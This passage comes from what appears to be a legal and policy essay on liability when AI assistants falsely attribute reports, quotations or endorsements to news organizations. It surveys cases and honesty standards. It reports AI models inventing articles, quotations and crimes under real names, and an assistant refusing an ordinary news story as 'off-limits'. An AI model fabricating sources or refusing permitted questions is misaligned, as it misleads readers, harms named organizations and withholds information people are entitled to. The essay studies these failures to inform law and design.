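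Stability had argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible for the images. The judge rejected this and held that Stability itself had used the marks. The watermarks came from the model's training images, which users had no say in. If a court took the same view of text, the company behind an assistant couldn't avoid responsibility for a false attribution just by pointing to the user's question. But Getty's case was easier in this respect, because someone who asks for a picture of a football match hasn't asked for a watermark, whereas someone who asks about a *Courier* report has mentioned the *Courier*.

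The case also shows how hard it can be to prove what real users received. Stability accepted that the model could produce the watermarks, but the two sides disagreed about the prompts Getty had used in its experiments, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The judge could not determine that the infringements were widespread or had continued in later versions. In a passage quoted by Press Gazette, the judge called the findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", and saw no basis for additional damages.

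The judge did not decide the passing-off claim because, according to Mishcon de Reya, it would have added nothing to the trademark claims. This made little difference to Getty, but it leaves publishers without a British ruling on whether a model's output can damage goodwill.

On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on a copyright point but refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark findings, according to the legal news site Mondaq. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* adds that Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission. Hogan Lovells' undated case tracker, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, lists an appeal as pending. Getty's appeal is unlikely to produce a ruling on passing off because it is about copyright.

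### ANI and the interview with Rahul Gandhi

Asian News International (ANI), one of India's biggest news agencies, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. NDTV's *ANI Sues ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Over Copyright, Fake Rahul Gandhi Attribution* reported that ANI complained about the use of its articles and also accused OpenAI of crediting it with an interview with the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi that never took place.

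The Delhi High Court has so far treated ANI's case against OpenAI as a copyright dispute. In *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (24 July 2026), Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction, which would have restricted OpenAI until the trial. Three of the four questions the court had set itself were about copyright, and the other was whether Indian courts could hear the case. Bansal's provisional view was that storing ANI's articles to train ChatGPT was lawful, and that ChatGPT's answers were not similar enough to them to infringe ANI's copyright.

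ANI's lawyer mentioned passing off, citing the American ruling that publishers could pursue Cohere over invented articles. Bansal discussed that ruling only as a case about copying and noted that it came at an early stage. ANI may therefore need to amend its claim before the court can decide whether the interview amounted to passing off.

ANI has appealed against the refusal. On 15 September 2026 the appeal judges formally notified OpenAI of the appeal (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*, 2026). They declined to make an order without first hearing OpenAI's side (Hindustan Times, *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content*, 2026). The reported ground of appeal is again about copyright. ANI argues that Indian law allows only "fair dealing" and not the broader American "fair use" (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply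 on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). The July findings are provisional and don't bind the judge who eventually decides the case.

If ANI did bring a passing-off claim over the interview, goodwill should be easy to prove. ANI sells news in India under its own name, and other news organizations pay for it because they trust its reporting.

Misrepresentation would depend on what ChatGPT wrote. If it produced a full set of questions and answers under ANI's name, the case would resemble Clark's, with an invented text presented as the claimant's work. If it wrote only that "Gandhi told ANI" something, OpenAI could argue that users knew they were reading ChatGPT's words. ANI would have the stronger argument, because a news agency's product is information, but no court has clearly extended passing off that far.

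An accurate credit would not be a misrepresentation in either form. In an example from the Delhi High Court's judgment, ChatGPT was asked for the latest news from ANI's website and listed four stories, each marked "(ANI News)". ANI had published all four, so the labels were true, though ANI objected to ChatGPT's use of its work.

The prompt would matter too. One of ANI's copyright examples concerned an interview with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, an Olympic javelin thrower. ANI first asked ChatGPT what she said about the Pakistani gold medallist, then asked it to "try to tell me exactly what she said". Bansal called the second request an adversarial prompt, meaning one designed to manipulate the output. This seems harsh, since it is normal for news readers to want someone's exact words. If the court took the same view of the prompt that produced the Gandhi interview, OpenAI could argue that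 ANI had created the problem itself. ANI would have a stronger case with an answer that an ordinary user had received, or one from a neutral question such as "Has Rahul Gandhi given any interviews this week?"

Damage would probably be the hardest element to prove. Bansal found no evidence on record that ANI had lost subscribers or revenue because of OpenAI. But that finding concerned copying, and a passing-off claimant can rely on damage that is likely but hasn't happened yet. A client newspaper might print the invented interview and blame ANI, or Gandhi's staff might refuse ANI a real one. If only one user saw the interview and nobody repeated it, though, a court could reasonably find the harm too small to count. Surveys in which people predict they would trust an outlet less after an AI error would help ANI only a little.

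Compensation would also be hard to calculate. Irvine received the fee he would have charged for an endorsement, but a reputable news agency doesn't sell the right to put its name on invented interviews. In October 2024 ANI had offered OpenAI a licence to its content for $7.5 million. Bansal took this as a sign that money could compensate ANI for copying, but the offer is little help in estimating ANI's loss from an invented interview.

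An injunction might be more useful to ANI, and passing off could support a narrower one than ANI sought in its copyright claim. Bansal was concerned that stopping OpenAI from using ANI's work would hold back the development of AI in India and affect millions of ChatGPT users. Ordering OpenAI not to attribute invented interviews to ANI would raise much less concern, because the public does not benefit from them.

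OpenAI might still find it difficult to comply. It told the court that it had blocked ANI's website from training and from ChatGPT's search. This addresses ANI's complaint about copying, but it also prevents ChatGPT from searching ANI's site to check whether an interview exists.

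## Do these doctrines give a workable liability rule for developers?

Trademark law and passing off give developers a workable rule for two kinds of false attribution: complete articles invented under a publisher's name, and false claims that an organization endorses the developer's own product. They work less well as a general rule because many false attributions are a few words long, reach one user and cause no loss that a court could measure. Defamation, negligence and consumer-protection law cover some of the remaining cases, but each has gaps.

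### What the doctrines have in their favour

Neither doctrine requires proof that anyone meant to deceive, though intent can affect how much a defendant pays. In *Romag v. Fossil* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that a trademark owner can recover an infringer's profits without proving wilful infringement, but that the infringer's state of mind remains an important consideration.

The claimant also doesn't have to prove copying. A copyright claim requires an answer that reproduces protected work, which an invented article doesn't do. A publisher that knows nothing about a model's training data can still sue over what the model wrote.

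Both doctrines allow injunctions, which suit an organization that can't value lost trust in money. Irreparable harm is one of the conditions for an injunction, and since December 2020, US courts have had to presume it when a trademark owner proves a violation, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

Trademark claims have another advantage over defamation claims in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A developer could try to use this protection against a defamation claim, but not against a federal trademark claim, because it doesn't extend to intellectual property law.

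How much this exception helps depends on whether Section 230 covers AI answers at all. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), a Bloomberg Government article by two lawyers, says it may not apply if an answer counts as the company's own product. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memo from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls the question unsettled. If Section 230 doesn't cover invented content, the exception gives a falsely named publisher no advantage over anyone else. It would matter more when an assistant accurately repeats a website's false claim about what the *Harwick Courier* reported, because the website provided that information. State claims, such as dilution under New York law, are less certain because federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state intellectual property law.

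### Who the doctrines leave out

Passing off protects goodwill and dilution law protects fame, so an organization's protection depends partly on how well known it is. A newspaper that closed decades ago may have no goodwill left, but an invented article attributed to it could mislead a historian as badly as one attributed to the *Guardian*. Misled readers can't sue under either doctrine, because both protect commercial interests. If an invented scoop flatters the *Courier*, there may be no one with both the right and a reason to sue.

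Confusion is hard to prove when an answer contains only a passing "according to", and a survey to measure it can cost more than a small newspaper could hope to recover. A claim can also fail before a court considers confusion. In LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court ruled on 1 June that a search company hadn't used the trademarks that appeared in its AI-generated overviews. Users had asked for cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes, and the overviews listed some and named the originals.

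EU trademark law requires the defendant to control how the mark is used and to use it in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found neither, reasoning that a reasonably attentive user would see an overview as a new format for search results and that the content depended on what other people had published. Judge McMahon took a broader view of commercial use in the American case against Cohere, but under a different statute.

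The Berlin reasoning, like the Australian ruling on Google's advertisements, is less convincing for invented content, because no outside author determined that content. A developer sued in Germany would still have good reason to cite the Berlin ruling.

### Ten thousand errors a day

Suppose an assistant gives 100 million answers a day, and one in 10,000 contains a false attribution. That makes 10,000 false attributions a day, or about 3.65 million a year. The error rate is made up, but it is far lower than the rates researchers have found in tests.

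JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* summarizes a study of Google's AI Overviews that the *New York Times* commissioned. The study covered 4,326 searches, using questions from a standard test of short factual answers. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. But the share of accurate answers that were "ungrounded", often because the sources didn't support them, rose from 37% to 56%. Accurate but ungrounded answers therefore rose from about 31% to 51% of all answers. Google's penalties would have fallen under a rule against wrong facts but risen under a rule against wrong sourcing. Not every ungrounded answer is a false attribution, since some links may only have offered further reading.

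A model gives so many answers that a court can't sensibly order its developer to make no errors. If a court banned all false attributions to the *Courier*, a developer that had reduced them from 100 a day to one would still breach the order every day. German courts can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach of an injunction, so 10,000 breaches a day could cost it up to €2.5 billion a day.

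A narrower order is more practical. A court could forbid a developer from repeating a particular invented report, or require its assistant to find a quotation on the *Courier*'s website before attributing it to the *Courier*. The second order would work only if the *Courier* let the assistant read its website.

Developers could also avoid false attributions by not naming anyone. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, predicts that companies liable for what their AI says about businesses will hedge or leave out names they can't verify. There is little evidence of this yet, but developers do have an incentive to do it, because readers and newspapers get much of the benefit of a correct citation, while the developer would be liable for a false one. The law allows accurate citations, but that doesn't much help a developer that can't tell in advance which citations will be accurate. But people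 want to see sources, so an assistant that named none might lose users to one that named them.

### Developer, deployer or user?

Control is the most useful test of who should be liable for a false attribution. Munich Regional Court I (2026) relied on it in a ruling against Google, reasoning that Google had introduced AI Overviews and that only Google could influence the underlying algorithms. Google both developed the model and put it into the product, so the court didn't have to divide responsibility between developer and deployer.

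Liability is harder to divide when a travel agency, for example, builds an assistant on another company's model. The agency decides whether the assistant searches the web, how it displays sources and what warnings it gives. The agency also receives the complaints. The developer knows more about how often the model invents sources, and only the developer can retrain it.

The deployer should usually be liable first, because it delivered the false attribution and can stop it fastest. It could then recover some of the cost from the developer under their contract. Bloomberg Government notes that business customers already ask AI companies for this kind of protection. But a small deployer may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers, so there is a case for also letting the named organization sue a developer that knew about a serious fault and hid it from its customers.

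Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the deployer's role more important. After releasing such a model, the developer can't see what the copies produce, correct them or recall them. It could fix the next version, but deployers could keep using the old one. Making developers liable for every answer from every copy would probably stop universities and small companies from releasing models. A deployer can add a search tool and check the citations. If someone runs a copy at home and shows nobody the answers, a false attribution misleads only that person and is unlikely to cause the named organization any loss.

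Users should be responsible for how they use a model's output. A user isn't at fault for asking what the *Courier* reported, but may be at fault for publishing the invented article without checking it. Quinn Emanuel points out that chat records can show what the user asked, what the assistant answered and whether the user had reason to doubt it. The user's carelessness doesn't excuse the company, because the article was false before anyone republished it.

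### Defamation in the United States

Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. Under American law, a claimant must show that the defendant communicated such a statement to someone else, was at fault and caused harm. Ordinary claimants usually must prove carelessness. Public figures, which probably include any large newspaper, must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

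False attribution can be defamatory. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over a profile that allegedly contained made-up quotations, including one in which he called himself an "intellectual gigolo". The Supreme Court recognized that an invented quotation can damage the supposed speaker by asserting something false about them or by suggesting an unpleasant attitude. It also held that changing someone's words doesn't amount to knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters their meaning. A newspaper could make the same argument if a model attributed an invented racist editorial to it. It would struggle to do so over a made-up report about a swimming pool, because readers who believed the report would have no reason to think less of the paper.

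*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how difficult such claims can be to win. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary included an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money, but the real complaint contained no such accusation. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

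Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, identifies three independent grounds for the decision:

1. **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the document, and the journalist had a copy of the real complaint and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. It took the journalist about 90 minutes to establish that the answer was false.
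2. **Fault.** Walters proved neither carelessness nor actual malice.
3. **Harm.** Walters testified to having suffered no actual damage, and couldn't recover any other kind.

AEI, an American think tank, argues that the outcome encourages AI companies to be open about their products' faults. That is true of the specific warning about the document, but OpenAI's general terms of use also helped its defence, so a company could respond to the ruling by writing a longer disclaimer that few people read. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and most users, unlike the user in this case, don't have the original document to check.

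Two cases against Google involve less sceptical readers. In one, Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that an AI Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The company estimates its losses at $110 million to $210 million. A federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

In the other case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots invented crimes, including sexual assaults, and attributed them to him. On 24 July, the judge refused to dismiss the claim (Adams, 2026). The ruling doesn't settle whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion, and Delaware's courts ask only whether success is reasonably conceivable at this stage. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917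 people who received false statements came from the chatbot itself, and Google replied that he could hardly rely on its output.

Starbuck's complaint also alleges that the chatbots cited nonexistent articles from mainstream outlets, according to Particle.news' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*. The outlets' names may have made the accusations more believable, but the defamation claim is Starbuck's. To bring their own, the outlets would need to show that the invented articles damaged their reputations, for example by making them look careless about accuracy.

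### Germany's rulings on Grok and AI Overviews

German courts have been quicker to hold AI companies responsible. In August 2025, the chatbot Grok posted on X that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any, and Grok's operator, xAI, offered no evidence that it had. In September, the Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) ordered xAI not to repeat the claim. It held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account, even though an AI had written it.

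Google's case in Munich began when someone searched for a publishing house and the German word for a scam. The AI Overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and unreachable customer service. It had confused the publisher with other companies. Google argued that it was only displaying what other websites had reported, but the court found that some of the overview's claims appeared on none of the linked pages. On 28 May 2026, the court held Google directly liable and banned most of the claims.

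The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links. It compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and reasoned that an overview would be of little use if users had to check it line by line. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees German courts converging on this approach. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle in 2025 that Google could be liable for AI Overviews, and an appeal court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law in May 2026. The Federal Court of Justice is due to consider the Hamm case. But the Berlin perfume ruling, four days after Munich's, went the other way on whether an overview is the search company's own content. The two courts applied different laws, and the Munich overview contained claims that its sources didn't, but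 these facts only partly explain the difference between the rulings.

The Grok and AI Overviews rulings concern false statements about organizations, not content credited to them. Grok's post also listed *Tagesschau*, a public broadcaster's news programme, as a source, and Google's overview cited a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher. Neither *Tagesschau* nor the law firm was a plaintiff, so the courts didn't decide whether the false credit had wronged them.

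Older German law would give a claim by *Tagesschau* some support. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an award of damages to Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an invented interview. The award rested on the general right of personality, which also protects companies to some extent, and Campact and the Munich publisher both relied on it. A more recent case, in which the songwriters' and music publishers' society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics, is less encouraging. Förster (2026) notes that the court held OpenAI liable for copyright infringement in ChatGPT's answers, even though users had written the prompts. But the court dismissed a personality-rights claim over altered lyrics that ChatGPT had credited to the wrong authors or presented as the originals. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) describes this as a claim about faulty attribution.

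### Negligence, impersonation and unfair competition

Negligence requires a company to take reasonable care, and a claimant to show what that care would have involved. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing that it made things up. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's reply that such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence". Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. A newspaper suing only for negligence would face another problem, because American and English courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses when the two sides had no prior relationship.

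The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has had a rule against impersonating businesses since April 2024. The rule prohibits falsely posing as a business or misrepresenting its affiliation or endorsement, when this is likely to affect people's decisions. Calling the *Courier* "our news partner" would fit this rule well. An invented recommendation from a lifesaving charity might too, and the FTC wouldn't have to prove that the charity was famous. "The *Courier* reported on 3 March" fits badly, because the assistant isn't posing as the *Courier* or claiming a connection with it.

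Only the FTC can enforce the rule, so a newspaper can complain to the agency but can't sue under it. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so 10,000 violations in a day could bring penalties of about $531 million. A court can impose these penalties only if the FTC shows that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. In February 2024 the FTC proposed making companies liable for supplying tools that they knew or had reason to know people would use for impersonation. The proposal would more easily cover a service sold for making fake newspapers than a general-purpose assistant that sometimes gets a source wrong.

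Two Japanese newspapers have brought a claim closer to the problem. In August 2025, *Nikkei* and the *Asahi Shimbun* sued Perplexity in Tokyo, each seeking 2.2 billion yen (about $15 million). Much of their case is about copying, but they also allege under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act that Perplexity damaged their credibility by giving false information while citing their articles. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* had sued Perplexity earlier that month, mainly over copying.

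The Japanese statute covers both confusing uses of a well-known name and false statements that damage a competitor's business reputation. A newspaper and an assistant that answers questions about the news are plausible competitors. In Berlin, the perfume company's unfair-competition claim against the search engine failed because the two did not compete. Perplexity could argue that a wrong summary damages its own reputation rather than the newspaper's. No judgment on the claim against Perplexity appears to have been published.

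| Legal route | Who can use it | Does it require fault? | Main difficulty over a false attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off and US false endorsement | An organization with goodwill or a trademark | No | Proving that readers are likely to be confused |
| US defamation | Anyone whose reputation suffers | Yes | A false credit may not damage the named organization |
| German personality rights | People and, more narrowly, organizations | Not for an injunction | The Grok and Google rulings were about a different kind of falsehood |
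| Negligence | Anyone to whom the company owes a duty of care | Yes | Defining reasonable care and recovering purely financial losses |
| FTC impersonation rule | The FTC | Only for civil penalties | Ordinary misreporting isn't impersonation |
| Japan's unfair-competition statute | A business whose interests suffer | Only for damages | No court seems to have applied it to an AI answer |

### Strict liability or reasonable care?

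Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its model's false attributions cause, however careful it was. Under a reasonable-care rule, it pays only if it failed to take sensible precautions.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 10,000 daily errors causes a provable loss, averaging $5,000, for a total of $50,000 a day. The company could add an automatic check that halves the errors and costs a hundredth of a cent per answer, or $10,000 a day. A reasonable company would add it, because spending $10,000 prevents $25,000 in losses. The American judge Learned Hand proposed this kind of comparison as a test of negligence in 1947, though courts rarely have such exact numbers.

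| Cost per day | Strict liability | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays without the check | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Company pays with the check | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Named organizations bear, with the check | $0 | $25,000 |

The company saves money by adding the check under either rule. What changes is who bears the remaining $25,000.

The best argument for strict liability is that the company should bear the cost of the errors because it earns money from the answers and can spread that cost over 100 million of them, at 0.035 cents each. The *Courier* earns nothing from the answers and can't prevent the errors. Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to decide whether the company's engineering was good enough, which matters when the company has most of the evidence.

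But the company can also reduce the remaining $25,000 by naming fewer sources. If it named half as many, it might save $12,500 a day, while readers would lose half of the correct citations. A reasonable-care rule doesn't create this incentive, because a company that takes the required care owes nothing for its remaining errors. Strict liability would also be riskier for small companies than the average figures show, because a single loss as large as the one Wolf River claims would equal about six years of the $50,000 daily total.

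Reasonable care is therefore the better basis for damages, provided that courts can define it. One objection is that they can't yet, and that companies will in effect set their own standard. Quinn Emanuel expects developers to defend themselves by showing that their precautions match the industry's, which would be a weak test if the whole industry did too little. Courts could start with cheap precautions whose absence is easy to prove. For example, a company that displays a quotation from a page its software has just fetched can check whether those words appear on the page, and would have trouble explaining why it hadn't.

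### A duty to correct after notice

A third option is to make the company liable once someone has told it about a false attribution. The main attraction is that the company would have a specific duty to stop repeating an error it knows about, rather than having to prevent every possible error. Bloomberg Government expects courts to treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of recklessness, which would help public figures prove actual malice.

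One difficulty, raised by Quinn Emanuel, is that defamation law usually judges fault at the time of publication. A complaint about a newspaper article arrives after the article is printed, but an assistant writes a new answer each time, so a complaint about one answer arrives before the next. Starbuck allegedly sent Google's legal department a second letter on 12 August 2025, and the first of the false statements at issue in the lawsuit dates from two days later. But the court record doesn't include the letters' contents, so it isn't clear whether they warned Google about the same claims.

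The Munich case shows that notice can fail and that correction is possible. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and that Google asked for more information on 24 February. Other overviews included explicit warnings not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

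A notice rule does little about errors that nobody reports or that never recur. If each of the 10,000 daily errors were a different invented article, shown once to one user, correcting them afterwards would prevent almost nothing. Correction would help much more if the assistant repeated the same false report whenever someone asked a popular question. The company would also need to block the claim in any wording, because the assistant may phrase it differently next time.

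Organizations could abuse the procedure to remove true statements they dislike. PPC Land has reported that German businesses systematically use EU complaint rules to get critical reviews deleted. A newspaper's complaint about a false attribution is easier to check than a restaurant's complaint about a review, because the newspaper can search its own archive. But a newspaper might deny having published an article it now regrets, so the developer should be able to ask for evidence, and the user should be able to see that an answer has changed.

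The Munich court left open whether Google's duty applies only after someone has pointed out a possible violation, because the publisher had pointed one out. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. It reasoned that such a limit would have left the publisher with no remedy for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove, because the linked websites had never made the claim and couldn't be sued for it.

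Courts can apply different rules to different remedies. German and Japanese law already allow an injunction without proof of fault but generally require negligence or intent for damages. Under this approach, the *Courier* could stop an assistant from repeating the invented asbestos report, and wouldn't have to examine how the model worked to do so. It would get damages only if it could prove a loss, and if the company had skipped a reasonable check or carried on after a complaint. Readers who had stayed away from the pool would still receive no compensation.

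## What honesty standard should a model meet, and what reduces false attribution?

A model should name an organization as its source only if there is confirmation that the organization published the material, or else tell the reader that the attribution is unconfirmed. Honesty depends on whether the model had grounds for what it wrote, so this standard can't come from trademark or passing-off law, which deals with whether readers are likely to be confused about a name with commercial value.

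### What developers ask of their models

In its *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI prohibits them from misleading people "by making intentionally untrue statements" or by withholding information that would change their understanding. This rule is hard to apply to invented references, because it isn't clear that a model producing likely words intends anything.

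Two other rules in that version fit better. Under the first, models must get facts right and, when they aren't confident, use a tool, hedge or decline. They should also leave out an uncertain detail if the answer doesn't need it. Under the second, which covers uncertainty, a confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

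One of OpenAI's examples, about MD5 hashes, applies closely to references. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. A model may recall the hash of "hello" because that hash appears all over the web, but for "gremlin" it should recommend a proper tool instead of guessing. Similarly, a model may have seen a famous headline or web address thousands of times, but it can't work out an obscure one by reasoning. OpenAI also marks a model down slightly for adding "If I remember correctly" to a correct hash, so hedging every citation wouldn't be ideal.

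A less helpful example is the approved answer to a user who asks why one company wants to buy another, which begins "There are reports suggesting". This hedges the explanation but asserts that reports exist, and a model could learn to write the phrase without having seen any reports. The approved answer on Paraguay's population is better because it credits the figure to Worldometer, a statistics website, and explains that Worldometer used United Nations data, so nobody would think the UN had published that exact number.

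OpenAI has since revised the document, announcing the version of 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes following relevant professional norms, which could reasonably cover the journalist's rule that quotations must be exact.

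The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the one it replaced. Mowshowitz mainly complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Attribution raises many difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Under its honesty norms, Claude should basically never lie. The norms rule out white lies and misleading statements that are technically true, but they cover only sincere assertions, so Claude can write a persuasive essay or play a role without being dishonest.

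OpenAI's honesty rule is a default that explicit instructions can override. In one example from 2025, a company doesn't want users to know that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is "I'm not sure". OpenAI adds that using a model to mislead others may break its usage policies. But the honesty rule alone might not stop a shop's assistant from following an instruction to falsely describe the *Harwick Courier* as a partner.

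### Measured compliance

Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI measures whether its models follow its Model Spec. They wrote 596 short conversations, with help from models such as GPT-5, to test 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

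These results include no separate figure for invented sources, and the test averaged fewer than three conversations per requirement, too few to measure one precisely. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each requirement is or how often it matters in practice. A model could score 87% overall and still cite badly, as GPT-5.4 appeared to in *Cited but Not Verified* when it searched most heavily.

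### What broadcasters want from an answer

The BBC and EBU approached the question from the other side, as organizations that assistants name. Their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* sets four criteria for a good answer to a news question:

1. **Accuracy.** The facts are right, and quotations match the cited source word for word and name the right speaker.
2. **Context.** The answer includes the facts and viewpoints a reader needs, and conveys how certain each claim is.
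3. **Opinion and fact.** The reader can tell them apart, and knows whose opinion it is.
4. **Sourcing.** Every key claim has a relevant source that the reader can open, and the source supports the claim.

The third criterion matters more to the named organization than it might appear. Copilot credited "an analysis by ZDFheute", from the German broadcaster ZDF, with the finding that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires. The finding came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. ChatGPT called Donald Trump's way of setting tariffs "simplistic" and attributed that description to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which hadn't used the word. A broadcaster with a duty of impartiality has good reason to object to both attributions.

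The broadcasters also count excessive caution as a failure. Copilot refused to discuss one of Norway's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, because the subject was "off-limits". Excessive caution can also lead an assistant to misrepresent an organization by denying that it published something. Perplexity wrongly told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had published nothing on why people hate Tesla.

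The criteria don't settle what an assistant should do when it has a fact but can't confirm the source. The *Toolkit* requires sources for all key claims, which could encourage an assistant to name a doubtful one. OpenAI's 2025 rule on inessential details could encourage it to name none. An assistant is more useful to a reader than in either case if it gives the fact and says that it can't confirm the source.

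### Where honesty and the law disagree

An answer can be dishonest and lawful, or honest and unlawful. The table assumes that the assistant's answer reached a user who believed it.

| What the assistant does | Is it honest? | Does the organization have a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a quotation from a village history society | No | Probably not, because the society may have no goodwill to damage |
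| Guesses that the *Courier* reported a fact that happens to be true | No | Probably not, because the *Courier* has lost little |
| Presents another site's product recommendation as Wirecutter's because a search index labelled it wrongly | Yes, if the assistant made a sensible check | Possibly, because neither passing off nor false endorsement requires intent |
| Calls CNN a partner long after the partnership ended, because the deployer told it to | No | Probably |
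| Accurately credits a story to the *Courier* | Yes | No |

The quotation invented for the history society misleads its reader as badly as one invented for a famous newspaper, so an honesty standard should protect readers however well known the organization is. But the mislabelled recommendation is a reason not to treat every legal wrong as dishonesty, because a developer may owe Wirecutter a correction for a mistake that no reasonable check would have caught.

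Intent is a poor basis for the standard because nobody can routinely inspect a commercial assistant for an intention to deceive, though researchers can sometimes find signs inside a model that it lacks an answer. It is much easier to check the company's records to see whether the software fetched a page and found the claim there.

### Four rules for naming an organization

These considerations suggest four rules:

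1. Name an organization as the source only after checking that it published the material. Otherwise, say that the attribution is unchecked.
2. Use quotation marks only for the source's exact words, and make clear that anything else is a paraphrase.
3. Express doubt about the source separately from doubt about the fact.
4. Never suggest that an organization approves of something unless there is evidence that it does.

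The first rule requires checking who wrote the material as well as where it appeared. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that were almost entirely news-agency text and carried a joint credit such as "[RTBF] with AFP". RTBF had published the articles, but crediting it alone made agency reporting look like RTBF's own.

The third rule is the one that assistants' usual hedges miss. A phrase like "if my sources are correct", which OpenAI recommends in its 2025 rules, expresses doubt about whether a source is right. It doesn't warn the reader that the source may never have made the claim. The two kinds of doubt can occur separately:

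| | The assistant has found the *Courier* article | The assistant hasn't found it |
|---|---|---|
| **The fact is well supported** | "The pool will stay open until at least September, the *Courier* reported." | "The pool will stay open until at least September. I think the *Courier* reported this, but I haven't found the article." |
| **The fact is doubtful** | "The *Courier* reported on 3 March that the pool would stay open until at least September, but the council may have changed its plans." | "The pool may be staying open until September, but I can't confirm that or tell you who reported it." |

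The fourth rule should hold even when the deployer instructs the assistant otherwise. A shop may have good reasons to keep its choice of model secret, and this does the user little harm. But a false claim that a safety charity recommends the shop's armband could influence what a parent buys, and it uses the charity's name without its consent.

### Satire, house style and memory

Satire and fiction need an exemption, because people don't expect them to be true. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks for made-up official statistics for a satirical article. In the approved reply, "the Ministry of Finance" announces that unemployment fell to 2.3%. This isn't a lie, since the user knows the figure is invented.

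People who come across a satirical article may not know it is satire. Alan Clark won a passing-off case over a spoof diary even though the newspaper had printed an explanation, because many readers would have missed the explanation. A model should therefore make the joke visible in the satire itself, preferably in the headline or byline. It should also use absurd figures, such as an unemployment rate of minus 40%, because a believable figure like 2.3% could circulate as a real statistic once someone copies it out of the article.

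A model can also imitate a newspaper's house style without breaking the four rules. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that software may be able to trace some facts to a source by matching text, but not the stylistic features of creative writing. Readers can tell that the *Guardian* published something from the newspaper's name at the top or the byline of one of its journalists, but not from style alone. A model can write about the pool in the *Guardian*'s style and leave both out. A journalism student loses nothing by this. A film-maker who wants a prop front page loses a little realism, though an invented newspaper will usually do.

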